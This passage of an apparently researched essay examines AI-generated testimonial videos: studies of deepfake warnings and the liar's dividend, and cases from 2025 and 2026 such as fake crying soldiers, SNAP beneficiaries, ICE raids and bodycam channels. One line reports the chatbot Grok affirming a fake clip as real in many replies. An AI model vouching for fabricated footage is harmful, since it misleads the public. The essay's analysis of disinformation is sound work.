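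Spearing and colleagues replicated the basic result in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. A warning that the podcast clip had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false" lowered judgements of guilt, but not to the level of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

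This result is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. The word "likely" leaves open the possibility that the accusation is true, so a warned viewer can reasonably move a little towards "guilty". Also, the people who saw no video hadn't heard the accusation in any form. Comparisons with them or with the slot machine control group can't show whether, after a warning, a false accusation influences people more as a video than as a written statement. Psychologists have known for years that text also keeps influencing people after it has been corrected.

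Warnings can also reduce trust in real videos. The general warning in the table above made the real recording less convincing, even though it didn't make people more likely to say that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings for that reason. Accurate disclosure may have a similar effect. *Seeing is not believing*, a study with 100 people, found that those who first watched clearly disclosed AI videos were more doubtful about the human-made videos that followed, and less confident in their own judgements, than people who had seen only human-made ones. This is the general distrust that Rini feared, though on a small scale and measured within one session.

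### Calling a real video fake

People with something to hide can benefit from that distrust, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the largest test of it, five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal over a politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks, then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. In some versions the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others the politician accused political opponents of a smear.

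When people had only read about the scandal, both kinds of statement increased support for the politician compared with silence or an apology. When they had watched it on video, this benefit mostly disappeared. In one of the two experiments that used video, blaming opponents still helped, but appealing to general uncertainty did not. This suggests that recordings still served the role Rini describes.

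In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought that conclusion premature, partly because many participants already knew the videos. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who read the apology (4.39 against 2.97 for one politician and 4.07 against 3.01 for the other). They were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

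The two results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments made different comparisons. An apology confirms that the politician was at fault, so part of the gap may arise because apologising lowers ratings, not because lying raises them. The American video experiments compared the lie with silence and had no apology group. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis fits this reading. Belief that the clip was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings, so a politician can look stronger by lying than by apologising even when most viewers don't believe the lie.

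So far, there is reasonable evidence that calling a real video fake works better than admitting to it, but little evidence that it works better than saying nothing. This could change, since Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, when few people could have made a fake video themselves. Both teams also studied politicians, who have supporters and a public record. Nobody seems to have tested whether a police department could dismiss a stranger's phone clip as fake, and the stranger would have much less standing to dispute the claim.

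### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether looking like a vlog or a bodycam recording makes a fake more believable. Xue's and Sarfraz's teams both removed the sound, and neither isolated testimonial formats. Xue's team varied the camera style by topic. A hurricane appeared in rough handheld footage through a car windscreen and an exercise scene in steady, natural light, so the effects of camera style and topic can't be separated.

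Shykula and colleagues come closer because they include both casual and official clips. They report human accuracy for each generator but not for each setting, and dividing their 1,151 answers about generated clips among three settings would leave few for each. They also excluded any clip with on-screen text or more than one visible face, which rules out timestamped footage and street interviews. Judging whether a clip is generated is also different from believing what the speaker says.

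A better experiment would cross three factors:

- Format: the same claim as a selfie message or as a newsreader's report.
- Origin: recorded with an actor or generated.
- Subject: sensitive, such as a hospital running out of oxygen, or trivial, such as a café running out of milk.

That makes eight combinations, each of which would need many clips so that one gifted actor or one bad fake couldn't decide the result. Each participant would watch a single clip with the sound on and say whether the event happened. The researchers would mention AI only afterwards, when they asked whether the clip was real. Another group would read the claim as text, to show what video adds. The recorded clips would also be performances, since the claim has to be the same in both versions, but they would be filmed rather than generated.

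The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that about half of viewers believe a claim and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points between formats. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists, the number of independent judgements for each format is:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half of people say yes, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Comparing two formats takes about 3,140 people, who can be spread across the origins and subjects. Eighteen answers from one person don't count as eighteen independent judgements, because people who trust one clip tend to trust the next.

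To learn whether the format matters *more* for sensitive subjects, researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a five-point gap between those differences takes four times as many people, or about 12,560. The largest detection study described above had 973 participants.

The experiment also raises an ethical problem because it works only if some people believe a false report about something serious, and the warning experiments suggest that telling them the truth afterwards may not completely undo the effect. Researchers could set the story in an invented town, as Spearing and colleagues did with their hit-and-run. But viewers have less at stake in an invented town, so researchers would learn less about how people respond to false reports of a massacre or an election.

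## Cases from 2025 and 2026

Since the autumn of 2025, invented testimony about a war, a cut in food benefits and killings by federal agents has appeared in people's social media feeds as AI-generated video. Fact-checkers and reporters have documented many of these clips, including who made some of them, how far they spread and what a few people did after seeing them.

### Crying soldiers from Ukraine

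In early November 2025, a clip spread showing a young man in a helmet, with a Ukrainian flag on his uniform, weeping in the back of a military vehicle. He says in Ukrainian that he is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a town in the east of the country, that he is only 23 and that he doesn't want to die. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es examined 25 posts about the clip on X for *The Ukrainian soldier who cries* (2025). The posts were in at least 13 languages and got more than five million views in a few days. About half of those views went to two posts, one in Hungarian and the other from Agencia Venezuela News, a website that regularly shares Russian disinformation. The website added its own logo to the clip, and later posts in Spanish used that version.

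Soldiers in Ukraine do film themselves at the front, so viewers who had seen genuine clips would recognise the format. A face filmed at arm's length also fills most of the picture, leaving out the unit, the location and anyone else a reporter could question.

Maldita.es found more than 15 replies in which Grok, the chatbot on X, treated the clip as real. One English reply cited the "amateur style, TikTok watermark, and unpolished speech". This is only indirect evidence of which features mattered to viewers, and the stated reasons may not be what produced Grok's answer. But Grok was trained on text people wrote, and presumably many people have written that roughness is a sign of honesty.

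The soldier's age should have raised doubts, because Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, and men of 23 can only volunteer. His helmet also didn't match army equipment. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) consulted Ukrainian language experts for *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake*. The experts thought the man's pronunciation of "Chasiv Yar" sounded unnatural. Viewers relying on Hungarian subtitles were unlikely to notice this, which fits the suggestion by Spearing and colleagues that people hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent.

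DW's *Fact check* (2025) used a face search to identify the face as that of Vladimir Ivanov, a streamer from St Petersburg. Other clips used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian streamer and critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York and has never served in an army. Unlike an invented soldier, Gubanov could say publicly that he had nothing to do with the clips, but that check will often be unavailable. According to GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by the news agency AFP, makers of pro-Russian fakes were already turning to generated faces by late November.

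The clip of the 23-year-old apparently came from fantomoko, a TikTok account that has since disappeared. Nobody has established who ran it. Myth Detector's *Video Fabrication Is Circulating, Falsely Showing a 23-Year-Old Ukrainian Soldier Crying* reported that the account also showed people in uniform with Russian flag patches and a man holding a Ukrainian flag near the Kremlin. Another of its clips showed a soldier weeping blood. Some of these clips would not have helped someone who only wanted to make Ukraine look weak, so the owner may have been trying out whatever drew attention.

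NBC News reviewed 21 AI-generated clips of Ukrainian soldiers weeping, surrendering or blaming their government for its article *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos*. At least half carried the Sora logo, and the soldiers spoke Ukrainian in only eight. TikTok had removed every clip that NBC News could link to a TikTok username, but copies remained on X and Facebook.

Experts quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* describe the clips as a new stage in the Kremlin's information warfare. The clips repeated Russian claims about forced mobilisation, but that doesn't prove Russia made them. AFP looked at more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. An analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, told AFP that the accounts were mainly pro-Russian or sympathetic and didn't necessarily show signs of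 coordination. An analyst at the disinformation monitor NewsGuard thought the clips were similar enough to make coordination possible, but said some users might simply want to earn money from TikTok. AFP also found clips of supposed Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment.

Later waves of videos drew on current events. In December 2025, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation warned about AI-generated soldiers who describe a collapsing defence, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025). Kohanets's *Ukraine Warns AI Fake “Soldier Videos” Flood Social Media* reports that on 19 January 2026 the center described further clips about shortages of food and equipment, which played on anxiety over power cuts. The center is part of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, so it has its own interest in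 how people see the war.

By April, the detection company Sensity had found more than 1,000 similar videos and analysed 60 of them. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that new or anonymous accounts usually post the videos on TikTok or Telegram, other users copy the successful ones to larger platforms, and pro-Russian military bloggers or websites then pick up the story. Sensity's founder, Francesco Cavalli, argues that no single clip needs to go viral if thousands of them reach small audiences. He may be right, but under his theory low view counts would not be evidence against an effect.

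Gubanov told NBC News that tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of users had left comments expressing sympathy for the soldiers or anger at Ukraine's leaders. AFP found that Russian and Serbian print media had picked up the clips. None of these investigations identifies a soldier who gave up or a government that changed its policy because of the clips. NBC News cites a survey in which 62% of Ukrainians were willing to endure the war for as long as it takes. That figure might have been higher without the clips, but morale had not collapsed.

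### American soldiers who ask for followers

During the Iran war in spring 2026, AI-generated videos showed American soldiers crying. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated videos of service members. Together, the accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views. In one clip, a woman surrounded by snow tells her parents not to worry, then asks, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?"

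The request for a follow makes sense only if she is talking to strangers, so the clip seems less like a private message. In a clip posted on 12 April, another soldier tells her father that it is almost Christmas. Commenters still seemed to think such clips were real, even some with an AI label.

The requests suggest that the makers wanted income. Accounts with large followings can earn money from a platform or send people to a shop or a scam. One Facebook page in the sample linked to a maritime jobs site registered with a phone number previously connected to fraud campaigns. But Facebook said the pages on its service were not earning money from the platform, and many of the accounts had no obvious way to make any. Their owners may have been building an audience to use later.

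Mistakes in the uniforms showed that many of the clips were AI-generated. One name tag was gibberish, "U.S." had three full stops, and rank badges were missing or in the wrong place. All three platforms removed the accounts after Tuquero asked about them. By then, according to the Military Family Advisory Network, an American charity, families of service members had seen such videos and were questioning what was real. Thirteen service members had died in the war by mid-April, so these families had reason to be frightened by a video of a stranger crying.

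Other people used the same kind of scene to make a political point. Tuquero (2026) reported in *Does this video show a US soldier crying* that X accounts focused on the Iran war shared a clip of a crying American who says she never chose the war and wants to go home. A viewer couldn't tell from the clip alone whether its maker opposed the war or wanted followers.

Writing in *Prebunk* in August, Thompson (2026) described AI-generated policewomen who smile instead of crying and ask viewers for a follow or a simple "Hello". The makers had produced versions for several countries, with uniforms and road signs to match each one.

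### People who claimed to be on food benefits

In October 2025 a US government shutdown threatened payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), also known as food stamps. On 28 October a TikTok channel posted a 15-second street interview in which a woman in Atlanta says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells most of them for cash, which would be a crime. The reporter holds a microphone with the logo of Fox 5, a local television station.

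The channel had labelled the clip as AI-generated, but other people copied it without the label. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, couldn't find the clip or its reporter on the station's website, and a veteran of the station didn't recognise the reporter. The microphone made the interview look like a newsroom's work, but it also gave fact-checkers somewhere to look. They would have had less to check if a woman had said the same thing into her own phone.

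The best evidence that people believed a clip of this kind comes from a *New York Times* analysis, republished in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). The analysis covered more than 3,000 comments on a TikTok interview that matches this description. Nearly two-thirds were written as if the interview were real. In hundreds of comments, people vilified the woman as a criminal, some in openly racist terms, and in others they attacked government assistance in general.

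On 31 October, Fox News's website ran a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", which quoted AI-generated TikTok videos as if real people had made them. In one, a mother says that taxpayers are responsible for feeding her children. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that Fox then rewrote the story under a headline about AI videos and added an editor's note. Fox later removed the article.

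Fox's mistake fits the finding by Wittenberg and colleagues that video mainly persuades people that somebody said something. The story depended on a beneficiary having said that taxpayers should feed her children, not on whether they should, and the clip seemed to show one saying it. An anonymous written post could have supplied the same quotation, but the reporter might have hesitated to treat its author as a mother on benefits.

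The makers' reasons varied or remain unknown. The Atlanta clip came from a channel that described itself as a "channel of possibilities" and didn't hide its use of AI. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) suggests that money is a motive, since TikTok and other platforms pay users whose videos attract enough interaction. It also describes a user who recognised a video as fake but still urged others to share it because it supported the user's views on benefit fraud. KFF's *Fake AI-generated videos perpetuate stereotypes about SNAP recipients* says the SNAP fakes drew millions of views and may have deepened misconceptions about who receives the benefit. This concern is reasonable, although the stereotype existed long before the clips.

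### Street interviews made abroad

In 2026, Australian fact-checkers repeatedly found fake interviews on Facebook pages with patriotic names. One page, Australia Speaks, started in January, and its clips had millions of views by April. In one clip, a Muslim woman complains about dogs in parks, and a commenter told her to "go back to where you came from". Facebook's information about the page showed that it was run from Sri Lanka, according to AAP's *AI glitches expose fake videos of Muslims complaining about Australia*. Dirga (2026), in *Foreign page uses AI videos to stir outrage against Muslims*, had earlier reported the same about another page, Inside Australia.

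Not all of the interviews were hostile to immigrants. *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews* (Atkinson, 2026) describes one from a page called Land of Oz in which a passer-by praises the prime minister. In June, *Aussie street interviews are AI fakes* (Lee, 2026) reported on another page run from Sri Lanka, Aussie Updates, whose clips imitated the branding of 7NEWS, SBS News and ABC News Radio.

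The complaint about dogs matters mainly because the commenter treated the woman as an immigrant rather than as one bad-tempered person. A page that posts many such clips can also make an opinion look common when no real person has expressed it.

In May 2026, the BBC reported on accounts that posted fake interviews in which women in hijabs say Britain should become more Islamic, along with scenes of Parliament under Sharia law. The operator of a page called Great British People claimed it was based in Yorkshire but ran it from Sri Lanka. According to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026), the page's clip of an elderly man crying over his pension had more than 1.3 million views.

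The BBC traced other operators to the United States, Vietnam and the Maldives using spelling checks, interviews and Facebook's tools. First News' *Do you think you spot AI content easier than your parents do?* reports that two video makers told the BBC they wanted to inform voters. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, said that people buy accounts set up in Britain and use them to try to manipulate opinion there. An operator 8,000 kilometres away is probably more interested in income than in British pensions, though location doesn't prove motive. The posts asked viewers to "share if you agree", which they could do without believing that the pensioner was real.

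### Immigration raids and arrests of agents

An AI-generated clip that spread on Facebook in autumn 2025 shows an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer leading a man in a Walmart vest towards a bus, where other employees are lining up. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* reported that it had 4 million views. An officer's patch reads "POICE", and one man's leg passes through the other. Some commenters pointed out the leg, while others discussed Walmart's hiring practices. The account that posted the clip also posted many others like it, and 404 Media argued that it did so because Facebook's algorithm rewarded them.

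In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Officials said that Good had tried to run over an officer and that Pretti had drawn a gun. Eyewitnesses' phone videos contradicted both statements. The videos served as the kind of backstop Rini described, at a time when generated clips about ICE were already common.

More fakes followed within days. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, reported that generated clips after Good's death showed women driving away from ICE officers, and people shouting at agents or throwing food at them. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined other clips, in which police arrest ICE agents in a New York subway station. Misspelt signs and stiff movements showed that the subway clips were fake. The Las Vegas police warned of a rise in generated images and videos connected with their officers.

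Experts told DW that fakes could drown out the real footage or weaken trust in it. Algorithms may well favour a dramatic fake over a real clip, but DW names nobody who rejected the recordings of Good or Pretti because of the fakes. DW used those recordings to correct the official account. The case does show that viewers looking for footage of real shootings had to sort through videos of invented ones.

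Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told Huamani that most of these clips probably came from accounts seeking clicks. He thought some viewers who opposed ICE might be watching them as "fan fiction", hoping to see resistance. Another company, TruthScan, collected more than 200 clips from one Instagram account, showing agents being chased by teachers and arrested by police. Each clip lasted exactly 10 or 15 seconds, the two lengths Sora offered.

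In February, the German public broadcaster ZDF used one such fake, a generated clip of children clinging to their mother during an arrest, in a report on ICE. The clip had a Sora watermark. ZDF apologised and recalled a correspondent from the United States, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien in *Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage*. Genuine footage of similar arrests existed, so the scene would not have struck ZDF's editors as unlikely.

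### Fake bodycam channels

South Korea has the clearest case of people acting on fake police footage. In October 2025, more than 50 AI-generated bodycam clips appeared there, showing officers handling assaults, arguments and drunk-driving stops. Financial News reported that the clips drew 12 million views on Instagram that month and that some viewers accused the police of suppressing civil liberties. According to *YouTuber arrested after viral AI bodycam videos spark real police complaints*, people also complained directly to the police.

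On 2 February 2026 the police announced the arrest of a man in his thirties who ran a channel called Patrol 24 Hours. The Asia Business Daily's *Not a Police Bodycam?* reports that the channel had over 30 million views in total. The police also suspected him of running illegal investment groups and selling AI pornography, so his motive was probably money. Viewers assume that bodycam footage comes from the police, so anyone who believes such a clip will blame a real police force for what an invented officer does.

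British clips tended to portray police officers favourably. In August 2026 an X user posted generated scenes of police tackling scooter thieves in London, with an admiring caption. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found visual glitches and no credible news reports of the incidents. Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* deals with a clip that insults a minority and has a satisfying ending. In a supermarket, the woman claims to be immune from arrest because she is Muslim, and an officer arrests her for theft.

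In the United States, makers repeatedly reused the plot of the armoured-truck clip, in which an officer picks on the wrong person. *Grokipedia applies a right wing filter to Wikipedia*, an issue of Indicator, a newsletter about online deception, summarises an investigation into YouTube videos in which police racially profile someone who turns out to be an FBI agent. The videos had over 300 million views, and YouTube banned 13 channels in response.

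In the latest example, on 30 November 2026, a Threads user shared a video of ICE officers arresting a nonexistent federal judge, Nadine Achebe Coleman, at a farmers' market, and commented that "this is exactly what's wrong". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Federal Judicial Center's directory lists five judges named Coleman, none of them called Nadine, and that a detection tool rated the clip 99% likely to be AI-generated.

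The story had started in February as a video of almost 34 minutes on a YouTube channel that lists its country as the Netherlands. A disclaimer there said that some scenes were "recreated with AI" based on credible sources. In November a TikTok account posted a four-minute version with different narration and no disclaimer. Even the original disclaimer was misleading, because the event never happened. Viewers who read it would have learned that some scenes were artificial, but could still have believed that the judge was real.

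### Real arrests with invented abuse

In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) described in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* how TikTok users had altered genuine footage of arrests with AI so that officers seem to kiss and grope handcuffed women and a few men. The footage apparently came from reality television programmes such as *D.U.I.* The users placed the altered scenes before longer videos of the same arrests, which suggests that they wanted to keep people watching. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, discovered the clips. TikTok removed the examples that Harrison Dupré reported to it.

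Here the patrol car, the uniforms and the people come from real footage, and only the abuse is fake. Some makers labelled their clips as AI-generated and for entertainment, but that does little for a woman whose face appears in one. Her neighbours may recognise her from the real arrest, and although an accurate label can keep them from believing the abuse happened, they have still watched a sexual fake of her.

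### What fact-checkers miss

Every clip above is on record because somebody identified it as fake, often from an error in a uniform, a sign or a limb. Clips without such errors are harder to catch, so published cases probably make fakes look cruder than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 fakes are crude and 20 are good, and fact-checkers catch half of the crude ones but only one in twenty of the good ones. They would publish 40 crude cases and one good one, so crude clips would make up about 98% of published cases but 80% of all fakes.

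Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and they favour clips that are already popular and concern subjects in the news. They might never examine a fake that deceived 300 people in one town about their local hospital. Full Fact published *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* as part of its work on Facebook content, so it would be more likely to find a clip there than in a private chat.

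Counting articles would make the problem look larger than the evidence supports, because several articles may describe the same case. Spanish, German, British, Georgian and Ukrainian organisations all examined the video of the weeping 23-year-old. Detector Media's *A fake AI-generated video of a “Ukrainian soldier”* mostly reports Myth Detector's findings, and Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* repeats NBC News' figures.

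In December 2025, European fact-checkers published 1,605 articles, of which 252 (16%) concerned AI-generated or altered material. GADMO calls this a record, up from 14% in November. The share could rise because fakes became more common or because readers became quicker to report them. It measures what fact-checkers spent their time on, so it doesn't tell us how much of what people see is fake.

### Views, comments and belief

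A view means that a clip played on somebody's screen. The viewer may have scrolled on after a moment, watched it three times or recognised it as fake, so Tuquero's figure of 29.6 million views does not establish a minimum number of people who believed the weeping Americans were real. Average views also varied widely by account, from 628 to 466,192.

Comments are better evidence of belief, but few viewers leave one. The Walmart clip had about 1,900 comments for 4 million views, fewer than one per 2,000 views. People with strong opinions about immigration are probably more likely to comment than people who suspect a fake and move on. The *New York Times* count of nearly two-thirds has the same weakness. The newspaper also used AI tools to help sort the comments, and it couldn't say whether fake accounts had written some of them. The true share of viewers who believed could be much lower, or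 higher if many believers didn't comment.

Even a comment that treats a clip as real may not mean that the commenter believes it. The user in Axios' report knew that the SNAP video was fake and shared it because it fitted an opinion. Someone watching ICE clips as fan fiction might cheer for the teacher without believing that she exists. Such comments look sincere to later viewers and may make the clip more convincing.

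People can also disagree about what they are looking at. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, that had been altered to make her appear to cry. An official defended it as a meme. A Republican consultant told Huamani that people who spend a lot of time online would immediately recognise it as a meme, but their grandparents might not. Viewers of a generated arrest video can disagree in the same way.

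Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* found that some Facebook users believed clips were real even though the Sora logo appeared in them. In India, people on X and Facebook spread a video of a man cooking biryani with gutter water, one of several fakes that demeaned Muslims. It also had a Sora watermark, and its creator had said it was AI-generated. Some of the people who shared it may have known that.

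The strongest evidence that people believed the clips comes from newsrooms that had something to lose by being wrong. Fox News had to rewrite and then remove a story, and ZDF had to apologise. Neither would have chosen that, so somebody in each newsroom almost certainly thought the clips were genuine. But these are only two newsrooms, and journalists working quickly on a story they expect to be true may not resemble other viewers.

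### Whether the format made the difference

No case shows what would have happened if the maker had used a plainer format. Claims about benefit fraud and forced mobilisation already circulated as text, and people who believed the clips may have believed the text versions too.

The fantomoko account posted dozens of clips of nearly the same scene, a man in uniform crying in a vehicle. DW found that most had only a few thousand views, while the most popular had more than 2.1 million, so the scene alone was not enough to make a clip spread. Chance, the platform's algorithm and the accounts that reposted the clips must account for much of the difference. These figures measure only reach, and a clip that few people saw may still have convinced most of them.

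In the original YouTube video about Judge Coleman, too, most of the false details came from the narration. The video moves for only 11 seconds, and then a narrator tells the rest of the story over a still picture. The opening seconds may have persuaded people to keep watching, or to assume that more footage existed, but anyone who believed the story was relying mostly on a voice and a familiar plot.

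The ZDF case further supports the idea that format matters. A television report on ICE needs pictures, so a written rumour about a mother and her children could not have filled the same few seconds. The generated clip was useful to the editors because it looked like bystander footage. This is a judgement about one newsroom, however, and a professional-looking fake might also have got through.

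## Uses that do not deceive, and uses in dispute

ZDF's editors used a generated clip because it looked like bystander footage. Other people want that look for reasons other than deception. A rule against generated vlogs and arrest videos would stop some fakes but also affect satirists, people who make history videos, and film-makers who need to hide a witness's face. Not all of these uses are harmless, and one led an Arizona court to throw out a prison sentence in September 2026.

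### Vlogs from the past

In 2025, clips about waking up in another century, shown through the eyes of somebody who lives there, became popular on TikTok. In the most-watched clip by Hogne, a 27-year-old Norwegian, townspeople cough in misty streets during the Black Death. It had 53 million views when the BBC published *'Amateur and dangerous'*, an article about the trend. DIZH's *AI-generated history videos*, a summary of an interview with the media scholar Roland Meyer, describes clips of gladiators and Titanic passengers who seem to be carrying smartphones. By 2026 there were also channels of history vlogs, such as Chloe VS History.

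Viewers know that nobody filmed the Black Death, so these clips can hardly deceive them about where the footage came from. The makers use the format to make the past feel close. Dan, the British maker of a clip about Pompeii, told the BBC that he wants to evoke a period and make people curious, and encourages them to do their own research. The historians in the same BBC article agreed that the clips have some merit, and one, Amy Boyington, said they could be a "gateway into history". Nobody seems to have measured how many viewers go on to read about the events shown.

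The same historians found plenty of mistakes. A railway track runs through Hogne's medieval town. In the Pompeii clip, lava pours out at the start of the eruption, although Pliny the Younger, an eyewitness, described something different. The clip also shows a modern loaf of bread, although archaeologists have found carbonised loaves from the time. In a clip about ancient Egypt, a teacher reads hieroglyphs in the wrong direction.

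Some historical errors are harder to notice than a railway track in the fourteenth century, and they mislead viewers more. Barbara Keys, a historian at Durham University, examined a clip of a worker at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on the day of the explosion. The reactor in it resembles pictures taken after the disaster, which she said makes Soviet technology look much cruder than it was. Viewers could get the wrong idea about why the accident happened without noticing that the clip implies a cause.

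Meyer's objection would apply even to a clip without factual errors. He says in DW's *Spotting AI-generated 'historical' images* (2026) that generators reproduce the clichés of earlier pictures, so the result is "not a window into the past, but a mirror of our present". The vlog format probably makes this worse, because a Roman who chats to the camera like a modern traveller seems more familiar than any Roman was. But the same objection applies to much historical film and fiction, which people don't usually want to ban.

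Dan labels all his clips as AI-generated. Viewers already know this about a scene set in Pompeii, and the label doesn't identify which details are wrong. A list of sources would help more, and Hogne said he might add links in future. He also pointed out that he works alone and that each video takes him eight hours.

### Why invented Holocaust scenes are different

Memorial institutions reacted much more strongly when people began generating scenes from Nazi concentration camps. In June 2025 the Auschwitz Museum asked a Facebook page called 90's History to stop. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) reports that the page had copied victims' names, dates and life stories from the museum's posts and combined them with generated pictures. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* gives two examples. The page replaced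 the grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch woman deported to Auschwitz in 1942, with a polished portrait, and invented a birthday scene for Léon Gorfinkel, a French child murdered there. NDTV's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* reports that a museum spokesman told AFP some pages had made up victims.

The historian Iris Groschek said in an AFP report carried by CBS News (2026) that by the end of the year some sites were posting such content once a minute. German memorials and archives published an open letter about it on 13 January 2026, and CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* reports that the German government supported their demands. Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms* gives the full letter, which describes invented reunions between prisoners and liberators,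 and crying children behind barbed wire. The signatories ask platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, stop paying the accounts that post it, and remove any of it that lacks an AI label.

One reason for the difference is that cameras existed in 1945. The historian Sebastian Kubon told DW that viewers should first ask whether anyone could have filmed the scene. Viewers can rule out a video of Pompeii this way, but not one of a camp's liberation, because Allied cameramen filmed such scenes, and invented footage can then compete with the genuine record. The Marine cameraman Bill Genaust filmed the American flag going up on Iwo Jima, in colour. Yet when DW examined a generated clip of American soldiers with the flag there, based on the famous 1945 photograph, it wrote that no film of the moment exists. If fact-checkers can overlook the real film, a fake could easily replace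 it for other viewers.

The Holocaust also has living survivors, and relatives who may recognise a name, whereas no one today can identify a relative who died at Pompeii. Holocaust deniers have spent decades looking for forged evidence, and each exposed fake gives them another excuse to dismiss real photographs. There is no similar campaign to deny that Vesuvius erupted. The signatories say, without giving figures, that users already question authentic documents more often, an effect that would follow from Fallis's argument.

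Most of the examples in these complaints are still pictures. A generated selfie message from a prisoner would be worse in one respect, because it would add words that no prisoner said.

The signatories stress that they don't oppose AI or digital remembrance as such. A project by the USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of survivors' testimony in Los Angeles, combines the two. Survivors answered hundreds of questions on camera. When a museum visitor asks a question, software plays the recorded answer that fits best, so every word comes from the survivor even though the conversation is artificial.

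### Satire that loses its caption

On 17 October 2025 a TikTok user posted a video in which a man in an ICE vest tells a crying woman, "Sorry Mom, this is my job." Tereszcuk (2025), in *FAKE Video Of ICE Agent Deporting His Own Mother*, quotes the caption, which first calls the clip "exclusive footage" from San Bernardino, California, and ends by calling it an AI-generated parody. The opening is part of the joke because it imitates how people post real clips, but anyone who reads only that far will think the video is real.

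In another clip from that month, federal agents seize a Chihuahua for breaking import rules. Malashenko (2025), in *Videos Of ICE Taking Away Cats And Dogs Are NOT Real*, found it on an Instagram account whose profile labelled its videos as AI-generated. Earlier posts showed the same dog arresting an ICE agent and dancing in Antarctica, so anyone who looked at the account would have understood the joke. An older clip on the same theme, which mocked television news, was disclosed as AI-generated in its hashtags.

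An explanation in an account's profile or a post's caption doesn't carry over when somebody saves the video and posts it elsewhere. The new audience gets only the picture and sound, as happened with the staged videos from Bodycam Declassified. The person who reposts the video needn't be dishonest, since people who share a clip because it made them laugh may not think to copy the explanation.

An absurd plot is still visible when a clip is reposted, but some plots are more clearly absurd than others. Few people will believe that a Chihuahua broke import rules, but an agent who deports his own mother is less far-fetched, because real raids do separate families. How absurd a clip seems also depends on what viewers already think of the agency. Some social media users described even the chase after a person dressed as a pickle as an immigration raid. A satirist could keep the word "parody" on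 screen throughout, which would weaken the joke somewhat. Using only plots as unlikely as talking dogs would weaken it more, because political satire often works by staying close to what the government really does.

### Hiding a witness and inventing one

David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows people fleeing the persecution of gay men and lesbians in Chechnya, a Russian republic. Being recognised could have put their lives at risk, so a visual effects team covered their faces with those of volunteers. The volunteers' faces moved with the refugees' own, so viewers could still see expressions that blurring would have hidden. The film tells its audience about the disguises. When one of the men, Maxim Lapunov, decides to speak publicly, the volunteer's face dissolves to show his own.

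The director Haley Watson wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries, but Jaime had since transitioned and hormones had changed their voice. The Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025) describes how Watson used an AI voice generator to recreate the earlier voice, with Jaime involved throughout.

In both films, the technology changes how a real person's account looks or sounds. The film-maker knows who gave it and can go back to them with questions. Viewers have to take the film-maker's word for this, because a disguised witness can look exactly like an invented one. As invented witnesses become more common, people who need a disguise will find it harder to be believed.

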